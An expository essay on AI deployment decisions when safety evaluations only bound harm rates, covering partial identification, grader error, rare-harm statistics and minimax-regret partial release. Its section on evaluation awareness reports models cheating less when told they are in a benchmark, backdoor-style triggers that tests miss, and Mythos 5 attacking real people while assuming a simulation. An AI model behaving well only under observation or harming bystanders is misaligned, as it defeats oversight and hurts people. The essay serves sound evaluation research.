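# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system when evaluations only bound its harms

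## The decision and the idea of bounds

An evaluation of an AI system is a set of trials in which its developer or an outside tester gives the system prompts or tasks and counts how often it does something harmful. AI labs run evaluations before they release a new model, and regulators have begun to rely on the results too. Both want to know how much harm the system will do once the public is using it, but tests usually resemble only part of that use. In that case, even a huge number of tests can only show that the harm rate in use lies somewhere between a low figure and a high one, and more tests of the same kind don't narrow the range. Sometimes the right decision is the same for every rate in the range. The decision is hard when release would be justified at the low end but not at the high end.

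Economists and statisticians have studied this situation for decades, mostly in medicine and public policy, where a health agency may have to pick a treatment while knowing only roughly how well it works. Their theory covers what the evidence establishes and how to choose when that is not enough to settle the decision.

### The choice

A lab that has finished testing an AI system, or a regulator with the power to stop the lab, can deploy the system to everyone, withhold it, or release it to some share d of users or uses. The best choice depends on facts the chooser doesn't know. Decision theorists describe those facts with a *state of the world*, which specifies everything that affects the outcome and is outside the chooser's control. The *state space* is the set of all states the chooser considers possible.

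To compare the options on a common scale, let v, the *net benefit*, be the benefit of full deployment minus its harm, compared with not deploying. Holding scores zero in every state because it is the point of comparison, but a lab that holds back a system with a positive v gives up v. A partial release, at a fraction d of full deployment, scores d × v if benefits and harms both grow in proportion to use, so that a release to a fifth of users brings a fifth of each.

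Someone who knew v would deploy if it were positive and hold if it were negative. They would never need a partial release, because its value always falls between those of deploying and holding.

### Sampling error and partial identification

A lab can be ignorant of v for two different reasons. The familiar one is *sampling error*, which arises because the lab ran a limited number of trials and another batch would have given a somewhat different count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this error for red-team benchmarks, which are collections of prompts written to provoke harmful output. A model that gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts may still, at 95% confidence, have a true harm rate of up to 0.57% on prompts of that kind. With 2,100 prompts, the upper bound drops to 0.14%. A lab can therefore reduce sampling error by paying for more trials.

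The other sort remains however many trials are run. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Charles Manski, an economist who developed much of the modern theory, traces the distinction to a 1949 article by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Koopmans asked readers to suppose that they knew the complete probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and to consider what they still could not determine. Whatever they still could not determine is a problem of identification. Manski's simplest illustration is a survey in which some people do not answer. Doubling the size of the survey roughly doubles both the number of answers and the number of blanks, and it still doesn't show what the people who left the blanks would have said.

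Kaur gives a short version for AI. Suppose all of a model's harmful behaviour occurs on one kind of input, which makes up almost none of the tests but almost all of real use. The model would pass its tests nearly every time and do harm nearly every time it was used. A clean test result therefore puts no upper limit on harm in use unless someone adds a *linking assumption*, a stated claim that ties behaviour in tests to behaviour in use.

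Under *partial identification*, even unlimited data of the kind collected would only narrow a quantity to a range. This range contains every value consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, and is called the *identified set* or the *bounds*.

### Worst-case bounds

Kaur's example is an extreme one. More often the tests are informative about part of real use and uninformative about the rest, and for that case Manski proposed a very simple calculation in 1989, in work on surveys with missing answers. It needs only the law of total probability, by which the average of a quantity over a whole population equals the weighted average of its averages within the groups that make up the population. Let y be an outcome between 0 and 1, such as whether a person has an illness. Some people's outcomes are on record and others' are missing, so:

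average y = (average y among the recorded) × (share recorded) + (average y among the missing) × (share missing)

With enough data, a researcher learns the first product and the share missing exactly, but learns nothing about the average among the missing except that it is between 0 and 1. Setting that average to 0 gives the lowest possible average for the whole population, and setting it to 1 gives the highest. The distance between these bounds equals the share missing. The bounds are *sharp*, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data, so justifying a narrower range requires further assumptions.

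The width of the bounds depends only on the share of data that is missing. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of a US election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people approached responded, and 54.4% of those who did preferred Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who did not respond, support for Trump lay between 0.7% and 99.4%.

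In 1990 Manski extended the argument to treatment effects. We cannot observe how patients who received one treatment would have fared on another, so those outcomes are missing. Suppose we want to know the average outcome if everyone received a given treatment. If outcomes are again scored from 0 to 1, the bounds on that average are as wide as the share of patients who did not receive the treatment. A related case, even closer to AI testing, is a perfect experiment run only on a group that makes up a known fraction of the population researchers care about. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), Manski points out that such an experiment still bounds the result for everyone, even if the group resembles nobody outside it, because the full population is a mixture of the group and the rest.

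Machine-learning researchers now use the same method. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses records made under an old decision rule to forecast how a new one would perform. Where the old rule never took the relevant action, it substitutes the lowest and highest possible outcomes for the missing ones. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) define an identified set for the harm that would follow from changing an AI agent already in service. When they tested two proposed changes, the existing logs alone were not enough to decide whether to approve them.

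### A worked example

Suppose a lab has finished testing an assistant. It knows that 90% of sessions in real use will resemble the tests. It has run so many tests that sampling error is negligible, and in them the assistant did harm in one session per thousand, a rate of 0.001. The remaining 10% of sessions are *untested traffic*, real use unlike anything in the evaluations, whether because users do things that nobody thought to test or because the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Call the harm rate in this traffic u. As far as the data go, u could be anything from 0 to 1, and each value of u is one state of the world. The overall harm rate is then

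0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × u = 0.0009 + 0.1u,

which lies between 0.0009 and 0.1009. As the general result requires, the range is 0.1 wide, the same as the untested share.

To get from harm to net benefit, let a session be worth 1 to the world, compared with the user doing without the assistant, and let a harm cost 50 in the same units. Net benefit per session is

v = 1 − 50 × (0.0009 + 0.1u) = 0.955 − 5u.

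If u is 0, v is 0.955, and if u is 1, v is −4.045, so the identified set for v is [−4.045, 0.955]. Because this interval contains both negative and positive values, the lab still cannot tell from its very large testing programme whether the assistant is worth releasing.

Suppose the lab had run only 10,000 test sessions and seen 10 harms. A 95% confidence interval for the tested rate would then run from about 0.0005 to about 0.0018. Moving across that interval changes v by roughly 0.06, while moving u across its range changes v by 5. A lab that spent its next year's budget on more of the same tests would be reducing the smaller source of uncertainty about v.

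The example already favors the lab by assuming that 90% of use resembles the tests closely enough to share their harm rate. Without this linking assumption, all real use would be untested traffic, and the bounds on the harm rate would be 0 and 1.

### Narrowing the range by assumption

The quickest way to eliminate the range is to assume that untested traffic is just like tested traffic. Then u is 0.001 and v is exactly 0.95. Survey researchers call the corresponding assumption "missing at random" and use it constantly. It lets a pollster report a headline figure of 54.4% from a response rate of under 1.4%. Whatever the context, the assumption selects one possibility from everything the missing data might have been. Dominitz and Manski find it highly credible where a well-understood random process decides which data are missing, as in an ideal randomized experiment, but seldom credible elsewhere.

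A *bounded-variation assumption* limits how far the unobserved group may differ from the observed one, so it is weaker than assuming the groups are the same but stronger than assuming nothing. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes its use in research on American crime policy, where Manski and the economist John Pepper studied how murder rates respond to laws permitting capital punishment. This requires estimating what the murder rate would have been without the law. One conventional method assumes it would have stayed at its level before the law, and another assumes it would have matched the rate in places without the law. Each method gives an exact answer, but the answers generally disagree. Manski and Pepper assumed only that the rate would have been within a stated distance of these levels. This weaker assumption gives a range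 instead of an exact answer.

In the worked example, suppose the lab assumes that untested traffic is at most ten times as harmful as tested traffic. That caps u at 0.01. The overall harm rate now lies between 0.0009 and 0.0019, and v lies between 0.905 and 0.955. Deployment is the best choice for every value of u from 0 to 0.01.

The conclusion then depends entirely on the factor of ten. The test data can neither support nor refute it because they contain no untested traffic, so any support must come from other evidence. For polls, Dominitz and Manski suggest following up people who did not respond and comparing past polls with election results. A lab could similarly use incident records from earlier releases, but these would help only to the extent that the new model and its users resemble the old ones.

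But the lab can justify release with a much weaker assumption than a factor of ten. Setting 0.955 − 5u to zero gives u = 0.191, so the lab should release under any assumption that keeps u below 0.191, which is 191 times the tested rate. At that threshold the overall harm rate is 0.02, or one harm in fifty sessions, which is the break-even rate when one harm cancels the value of fifty sessions. A critic who accepts the other numbers but wants to block the release would have to argue that untested traffic might go wrong in nearly one session out of five. That may sound far-fetched for an ordinary mix of unforeseen requests, but it may be plausible if the untested traffic comes largely from skilled people trying to make the assistant misbehave.

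Working back from the turning point also partly answers the complaint that bounds of this kind have a sharp cutoff. Under the ten-times assumption, a u of 0.0100 is possible and a u of 0.0101 is impossible, and nobody believes anything so exact. Dominitz and Manski think dividing states into possible and impossible is too rigid in general, and propose giving each state a degree of membership in the state space, a number from 0 to 1. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one. In the worked example, the exact cutoff does not matter as long as it is well below 0.191, but it matters a good deal if the lab's uncertainty about the ceiling runs from, say, 0.1 to 0.3.

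Manski's *law of decreasing credibility* describes the trade the lab is making here. The more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less believable the conclusion becomes. The rows of the example follow this pattern.

| Assumption about untested traffic | u | Overall harm rate | Net benefit v | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.0009 to 0.1009 | −4.045 to 0.955 | Depends on u |
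| At most ten times the tested rate | 0 to 0.01 | 0.0009 to 0.0019 | 0.905 to 0.955 | Deploy |
| Same as the tested rate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.95 | Deploy |

Each step down the table reaches a sharper conclusion by relying on a claim that is harder to defend. The last step gives the lab nothing it can use, because the decision was already settled one row higher. But the law only provides an ordering. It doesn't specify how much credibility is lost by adding a given assumption, or where to stop, and stopping too early is also a mistake. Dominitz and Manski use the word "nihilist" for a decision maker who disregards credible information and so works with a needlessly large state space. A lab that had good evidence that u is below 0.1 but insisted on the full range from 0 to 1 would keep deliberating over a choice that its own evidence had settled.

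### Dominated options and ambiguity

An option is *dominated* if some other option does at least as well in every possible state and strictly better in at least one. Under the ten-times assumption, full deployment does better than holding in every state. It also does better than any partial release, which would produce only a fraction of a benefit that is certain to be positive. Nearly all decision theorists would reject dominated options, which here leaves only full deployment.

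With no assumption about u, no option can be ruled out. The lower bound v_L is −4.045 and the upper bound v_U is 0.955. Because zero lies between them, the data do not determine whether to deploy, a situation called *ambiguity*. Full deployment is best if u is below 0.191, and holding is best if u is above it. A partial release is never best in any state, but it is not dominated, because it beats holding when u is below 0.191 and beats full deployment when u is above it.

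Whether a wide range makes the decision ambiguous also depends on the stakes. With the harm rate still between 0.0009 and 0.1009, deploying would be best for every u if a harm cancelled the benefit of fewer than about 9.9 sessions, and holding would be best for every u if it cancelled the benefit of more than about 1,111. In the lab's example, a harm cancels the benefit of 50 sessions, so the best choice depends on u.

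The bounds give the possible values of u and not their probabilities. Values below 0.191 fill about 19% of the range, but concluding from this that deployment has a 19% chance of being right adds the assumption that all values of u are equally probable.

Manski argues that nobody can show that one undominated option is optimal. A chooser can at most follow a reasonable rule, and several rules could be called reasonable. The *minimax-regret rule* is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice available in the true state of the world. The *Bayesian rule* is to put a probability distribution, called a prior, on the unknowns and choose the option with the highest expected net benefit. The *robust Bayes rule* replaces the single prior with a set of priors and guards against the least favourable one. The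 *maximin rule* is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. AI labs and their regulators mostly don't use these rules by name. They set thresholds, which are levels of measured capability or risk that call for a fixed response, and they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

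## Why evaluations bound harm instead of measuring it

The lab in the worked example has only one problem, which is that a tenth of its traffic doesn't resemble its tests. It knows the harm rate in the other nine tenths almost exactly, and it counted the harms correctly. Real labs have other problems too. Some harms are so rare that an affordable test will usually miss them. Some models behave differently when their input looks like a test, and the graders that count the harms are often language models that make errors. Running more tests of the same kind helps only with the rare harms, and even then the number needed can be impractically large.

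### Rare harms

If a model does harm with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it does no harm in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A model that does harm once in a thousand prompts therefore has a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of doing no harm on AdvBench, a widely cited benchmark of 520 prompts.

Kaur's upper bound of 0.57% for a clean result on 520 prompts comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − p)^520 equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 0.0057. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one harm more than 95% of the time. The bound is approximately 3/n for n prompts, so halving it requires doubling the number of prompts.

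Kaur works out the chance of a clean result for a range of harm rates and test sizes:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Prompts needed to get the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

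All of this is sampling error, and a big enough test would remove it. But the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Even in a test with 100,000 prompts, a model that does harm on average once in 100,000 prompts would show no harm more than a third of the time.

Whether that matters depends on how bad the harm is. In the worked example the break-even rate is one in 50, and about 150 clean trials are enough to rule that rate out with 95% confidence. A harm that cancelled the value of 100,000 sessions would have a break-even rate of one in 100,000, and ruling that out would take about 300,000 clean trials. A lab that can run only 100,000 trials, all of them clean, is left with a range that includes some rates at which it should release the system and others at which it should not. More data would in principle shrink the range, but the lab can't collect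 it, so for its decision the range is effectively an identified set.

Kaur makes the same point in terms of evidence. Suppose a model does harm either once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. It would pass 520 prompts clean 59% of the time at the higher rate and 77% of the time at the lower one, so a clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by only 0.77. For a fixed number of prompts, this factor approaches 1 as harms get rarer, and a factor of 1 would mean the result was no evidence at all. If a lab can run at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds once the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because the rates for such harms are largely unmeasured. Kaur decides separately how far the odds have to move before release, based on how bad it would be to release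 an unsafe model or delay a safe one.

These figures also assume that the trials are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Benchmark developers tend to write a small number of templates and then paraphrase them, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If each template has 25 versions and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts then provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough adjustment, but it always reduces the effective number of prompts.

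Published results can leave the unit of counting unclear. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, reported that its early model Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Counted by prompt, the harm rate is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters for release because users receive responses.

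Red-teaming can be a more efficient way to learn about rare harms than running more benchmark prompts. Suppose a skilled red team gets dangerous output from 90% of the models that are capable of it, and appears to get it from 10% of those that are not. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts to shift the odds as much when distinguishing a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. The 90% and 10% are illustrative. To measure the 90%, a lab has to run its campaign against a model it knows is capable of the harm, and Kaur finds that almost no lab reports the results of such a test. The calculation also assumes that the new model responds to the red team as the reference model did. If the new model detects the test and withholds dangerous output, a failed campaign is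 weaker evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

### Inputs the tests leave out

Kaur argues that without an assumption linking tests to real use, no number of clean results puts an upper limit on harm there. The argument doesn't show how much tests differ from real use, so Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. A second method, which compares meaning instead of wording, gave nearly the same figures.

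This is weaker evidence than it looks. The real queries came from ordinary users, while the designers of red-team benchmarks want their prompts to look like attacks. The benchmarks could therefore be very different from everyday use and still resemble what attackers do. Nobody can check, because there is no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building one should come before expanding the existing benchmarks.

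How wrong might an estimate of harm be when the tests mostly miss the inputs that matter? Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives a minimum. Imagine two models, one safe and one unsafe, that behave identically except on certain *trigger* inputs, where the unsafe one does worse. A tester draws inputs at random from a fixed test set, sees only the outputs, and then estimates the model's average loss in real use, where loss is a score from 0 (no harm) to 1. Four quantities matter:

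- ε is the chance that a test input is a trigger.
- δ is the chance that an input in real use is a trigger, and is larger than ε.
- L is the gap between the unsafe model's average loss on triggers and its average loss on everything else.
- m is the number of tests.

Whatever method the tester uses, for at least one of the two models the average error of the estimate is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

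With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the m tests hits a trigger, and the two models produce identical records. Their losses in real use still differ by at least δL. A tester who can't tell the models apart will favour the wrong one at least half the time, and each time the estimate will be off by at least half of that difference. The average error is therefore at least a quarter of the difference, which explains the quarter in the formula. This figure is cautious, because the best guess a tester with no information can make is the midpoint, which is off by half the difference for either model.

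In Srivastava's example, a manufacturer tests a self-driving car on drives that include very little snow, but the buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip, so δ is about 1. Srivastava gives no other numbers, but suppose that one test drive in 10,000 is snowy, and that an unsafe version of the car makes a serious error on an extra 20% of snowy drives. Then ε is 0.0001, L is 0.2 and δL/4 is 0.05. After 1,000 test drives the minimum error is 0.045, so any estimate of how often the car will go wrong for this buyer is off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average for at least one of the two versions, safe or unsafe. After 10,000 drives the minimum is 1.8 points, and after 50,000 it is about 0.03 points.

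More data slowly lowers the minimum error here because the tests include a little snow. If they included none, ε would be 0, (1 − ε)^m would equal 1 for every m, and the minimum would stay at 5 points. The same is true of the untested traffic in the worked example, where ε is 0, δ is 0.1 and L can be almost 1, so the minimum error is about 0.025 however many tests the lab runs. That is larger than 0.02, the harm rate at which the lab should change its decision.

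One objection is that a tester who thinks of snow can include it in the tests. Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each input in light of the earlier answers, and the guaranteed error is then far smaller, (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers and 1,000 tests, it is less than 0.000005. In the proof, the triggers are placed at random, so no strategy finds them faster than chance, but real use then rarely hits them either. To get a large error against this kind of tester, Srivastava has to assume that the triggers work like a cryptographic lock, which only someone with a secret key can open. That assumption is reasonable for a planted backdoor but fits bad weather poorly. For ordinary gaps between tests and use, the formula for random testing matters most where nobody has thought of the condition that causes the trouble.

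### Models that recognise a test

A lab could find every relevant kind of input and still get the wrong answer if its model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about what tests can establish when this happens.

The theorem concerns hypotheses about a model, each of which describes how the model would behave in every possible interaction. It makes three assumptions. First, the testers see the model in only a limited set of interactions. Second, some hypotheses let the model's behaviour depend on a signal, meaning anything the model can observe that is more common in tests than in use, such as a certain style of prompt. Third, at least two hypotheses agree about everything that happens in the tests but disagree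 about something that happens outside them. Any set of test records is then equally probable under those two hypotheses, so no analysis of the records can tell them apart, however often the lab repeats the tests.

The proof is this short because it relies mostly on the last assumption. Santos-Grueiro defends that assumption by arguing that a large language model is flexible enough for many different hypotheses to fit any finite set of observations. This means testers can't rule out misbehavior outside the tests, but it isn't evidence that a given model misbehaves there. Santos-Grueiro therefore describes the result as conditional, not as a general proof of impossibility. The theorem also doesn't require a model to intend to deceive. A model that relies on some quirk of the test format, and fails when the quirk is missing, can produce the same test records as one that behaves well only when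 it thinks someone is watching.

Santos-Grueiro also shows how the problem could be limited. A model can act on the difference between tests and use only as far as it can observe that difference. If V is the largest gap between tests and use in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the amount of information the model's observations carry about whether it is being tested or used, then V is at most √(2I), which is zero when I is zero.

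A simpler version of this argument gives a figure for the worked example. The lab should hold the assistant back only if u is above 0.191. Since the tested rate is 0.001, the chance of harm would have to be at least 0.19 higher in untested sessions than in tested ones. That is possible only if an ideal guesser, given an equal mix of the two kinds of session and only what the model can observe, could sort them correctly at least 59.5% of the time. If the lab could prove that no guesser can do better than 55%, u would be at most 0.101, and the lab should release the assistant. This argument helps only with untested sessions that look like tests, because requests that nobody thought to include in the tests are easy to tell apart from them.

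Current models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before their release, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near the American level in a few months.

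But the 96% is a rate of suspicion inside tests, and its importance depends on the rate outside them. A model that also suspected a test in 96% of its real sessions could not use its suspicion to behave better in tests than in real use. Suspicion also may not affect what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, draws on a narrower figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for its model Opus 5.5. To put limits on u, a lab would need to know whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and by how much. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about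 either.

Two studies from November 2026 did look at behaviour, and their results point in opposite directions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, and even the runs without the extra line were tests. Still, if a lab's tests were as recognisable as the labelled runs and real use were like the unlabelled ones, its results would understate cheating by a factor of about five. The worked example's assumption that untested traffic is at most ten times as harmful would have more than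 covered that.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. In each long task, an agent met a warning, restriction or other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was for. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model may therefore do badly in a test because it has misread what the testers want, and do better in real use, where there is no test purpose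 to guess.

These results mean that a lab can't rely on the easiest linking assumptions. It can't treat the tested rate as a minimum by assuming that models always behave better in tests, or as a maximum by assuming that tests are always harder than real life. The rate in deployment may be higher or lower than the tested rate, and the gap may change from one model to the next, as it seems to have done between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Running the same tests more times would measure the tested rate more precisely but wouldn't show whether it is too high or too low.

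Bad behaviour in a test counts against a model even if the model believed that nothing was real. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. Such an attack tampers with something its victims depend on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. On their advice, a model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens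 a clean result much more than a bad one.

### Graders that make mistakes

So far we have simply counted the harms in each test, but someone first has to decide whether each output is harmful. When there are thousands of outputs, another language model usually does this grading. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) examines what can be learned from such graders about θ, the share of outputs that are truly harmful.

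Without outside evidence on the graders' accuracy, the answer is nothing. Suppose a grader flags 10% of outputs. It may be perfect, in which case θ is 10%. Or every flag may be a false alarm, and θ is zero. Or every output may be harmful and the grader misses nine in ten, in which case θ is 100%. In general, the share of outputs that receive any given set of grades is

(1 − θ) × (share among harmless outputs) + θ × (share among harmful outputs).

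If the graders respond exactly the same way to harmful and harmless outputs, the two shares are equal, θ drops out, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 fits the data.

Collecting more grades doesn't help. The same grader may repeat its mistake, and different language models may make the same mistakes because they learned from much of the same material. The range stays at [0, 1] even under the mild assumption that graders flag harmful outputs at least as often as harmless ones, because they might flag both equally often. Chen and colleagues show that, at any sample size, a 95% confidence interval valid for any grader errors must cover all of [0, 1] at least 90% of the time.

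What does help is *calibration*, checking the grader against outputs whose true labels are known. Suppose the checks show that it flags at least a share a of harmful outputs and clears at least a share b of harmless ones. If it flags a share w of everything, then

(w + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ w/a,

with the lower limit set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit set to 1 if it gives more than that. The upper limit holds because the grader flags at least aθ of all outputs on account of the harmful ones alone. For the lower limit, the most it can flag is all of the harmful outputs plus a share 1 − b of the harmless ones.

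Chen and colleagues apply this to 1,000 chatbot responses, of which experts judged 65% to be toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. It caught 79.5% of the toxic ones and cleared 87.1% of the rest, which puts θ between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the accuracy figures widens the range to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Adding GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as graders did not narrow the range. Using only the number of votes, without the record of which model gave which grade, widened it to between 34.8% and 73.1%.

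Calibration gives a range here because it supplies only minimum accuracies. If the lab treated 79.5% and 87.1% as the exact accuracies, it could solve for θ and get 65%. That answer has to be right here because the accuracy figures come from the same 1,000 responses. Applying them to new material requires another linking assumption, about the grader, and for rare harms that assumption has to be extremely precise.

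Suppose the lab in the worked example had a grader exactly as accurate as GPT-4 was here. The true harm rate in tested traffic is still 0.001, but the grader would flag about 13% of sessions, nearly all of them harmless. The limits on the tested rate would then be 0.0008 and 0.163. The break-even rate of 0.02 falls between them, so the lab would no longer know whether to release the assistant, even if all real use resembled its tests. If the lab treated the grader's accuracy figures as exact, it would recover the true rate of 0.001. But if it believed that the grader cleared 87.5% of harmless sessions when it actually cleared 87.1%, it would estimate 0.007, seven times the true rate.

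The lab could pay people to check every flagged session, which would remove most of the false alarms but require reading 13% of the traffic. It would still have to check a sample of the unflagged sessions to find out what the grader had missed. More data helps here, provided it is of a different kind from the grades. Human checkers are imperfect too. In the toxicity study, three human annotators working separately agreed with the experts' final verdict on 84% to 86% of responses, and GPT-4 agreed on 82%.

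### What tests do establish

Some critics conclude from problems like these that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur wrote partly to answer them, and for common harms the answer is convincing. If a model does harm on one prompt in 100, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful responses, and seven of the eight suites in Kaur's review have at least that many prompts. Finding none on 520 prompts cuts the odds that the rate is one in 100, rather than one in 200, by a factor of about 14. Kaur finds no claim that strong in the labs' own reports.

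At that rate, even a single harm in 520 prompts counts in the model's favour. A model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harms, and one with half that rate between two and three, so a count of one suggests the lower rate and divides the odds of the higher one by about seven. When harms are rarer, a clean result is less informative because it is likely at either rate. For 520 prompts, one observed harm is more informative than a clean result if the harm rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000. At one in 10,000, it is about 26 times as informative.

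This is compatible with Santos-Grueiro's view that behavioural tests can find specific failures, show how well a model resists known kinds of attack, and bound harm under test conditions. The lab in the worked example has already gained all of this from its tests, so the only remaining dispute about release is over the untested tenth of use.

Tests are worse at showing that a new model is safer than the one it replaces, which labs often want to claim. A test needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 22.6%, according to Kaur.

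## Choosing the smallest maximum regret

The lab in the worked example knows only that v, the net benefit per session, lies between −4.045 and 0.955. The minimax-regret rule lets the lab choose without estimating how probable any value in the range is. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) traces the rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Planners have since proposed it for flood defences and waste management, and National Grid has used it in yearly decisions about which parts of the UK's electricity network to reinforce.

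Charles Manski applied the rule to partial identification. In 2000 he connected identification problems with decisions under ambiguity. He began to account for sampling error in 2004, and in 2007 he derived a formula for how a planner following the rule would divide a population between two treatments. A lab that can release a system to some of its users can apply the same formula.

### Doing tolerably well in every state

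Manski starts with a planner who has no credible basis for a prior. This planner can't maximise expected benefit, but can still look for an option that never falls far short of the best one available. Manski describes an option whose largest regret is small as "uniformly near optimal across all states".

The maximin rule doesn't need a prior either, but it compares options only by their worst outcomes, which can lead to odd choices. Suppose that in one state of the world a rival's system causes a disaster, and society loses 100 if the lab holds back its own assistant and 101 if the lab deploys it. In every other state, deploying gains 50 and holding back gains nothing. Under the maximin rule, the lab would hold back, giving up a possible gain of 50 to avoid an extra loss of 1 in a disaster it can't prevent. The largest regret is 1 for deploying and 50 for holding back, so under the minimax-regret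 rule the lab would deploy.

Anderson and Zachary warn about cases of this kind. They compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options, and costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Using the probabilities to choose the option with the lowest average cost would have given 0.325. Minimax regret came close to that without using the probabilities, although equally likely scenarios suit a rule that treats all scenarios alike.

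Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, prefer regret for a related reason. They study a decision maker with data of unknown quality. In the worst case the data contain no information, so a maximin chooser would ignore them. A chooser who minimises maximum regret also has to guard against ignoring data that turn out to be good.

The rules agree when the best achievable outcome is the same in every state, because regret is then a fixed number minus the outcome. In the lab's problem, the best achievable outcome is 0.955 if u = 0 and 0 if u = 1, so the rules can disagree.

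### The rule with known bounds

Suppose the lab releases the assistant to a share d of its users. If v is positive, full deployment would have been best, yielding v. The partial release yields d × v, so its regret is (1 − d)v, which is at most (1 − d)v_U. If v is negative, holding would have been best, and the partial release has a regret of d|v|, which is at most d|v_L|.

Raising d reduces the regret from benefits missed and increases the regret from harm done. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal:

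(1 − d)v_U = d|v_L|, which gives d = v_U / (v_U − v_L).

The largest regret is then v_U|v_L| / (v_U − v_L). With the lab's bounds, d is 0.955/5 = 0.191 and the largest regret is 0.773.

| Option | Regret if u = 0 | Regret if u = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0.955 | 0 | 0.955 |
| Release to 19.1% | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Deploy to everyone | 0 | 4.045 | 4.045 |

Holding and full deployment each have no regret in some states and a lot in others. The partial release has some regret in nearly every state, but its maximum regret is smaller than that of either alternative.

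The formula gives the fraction of v's range that lies above zero, so 0.191 is also the value of u at which the lab breaks even.

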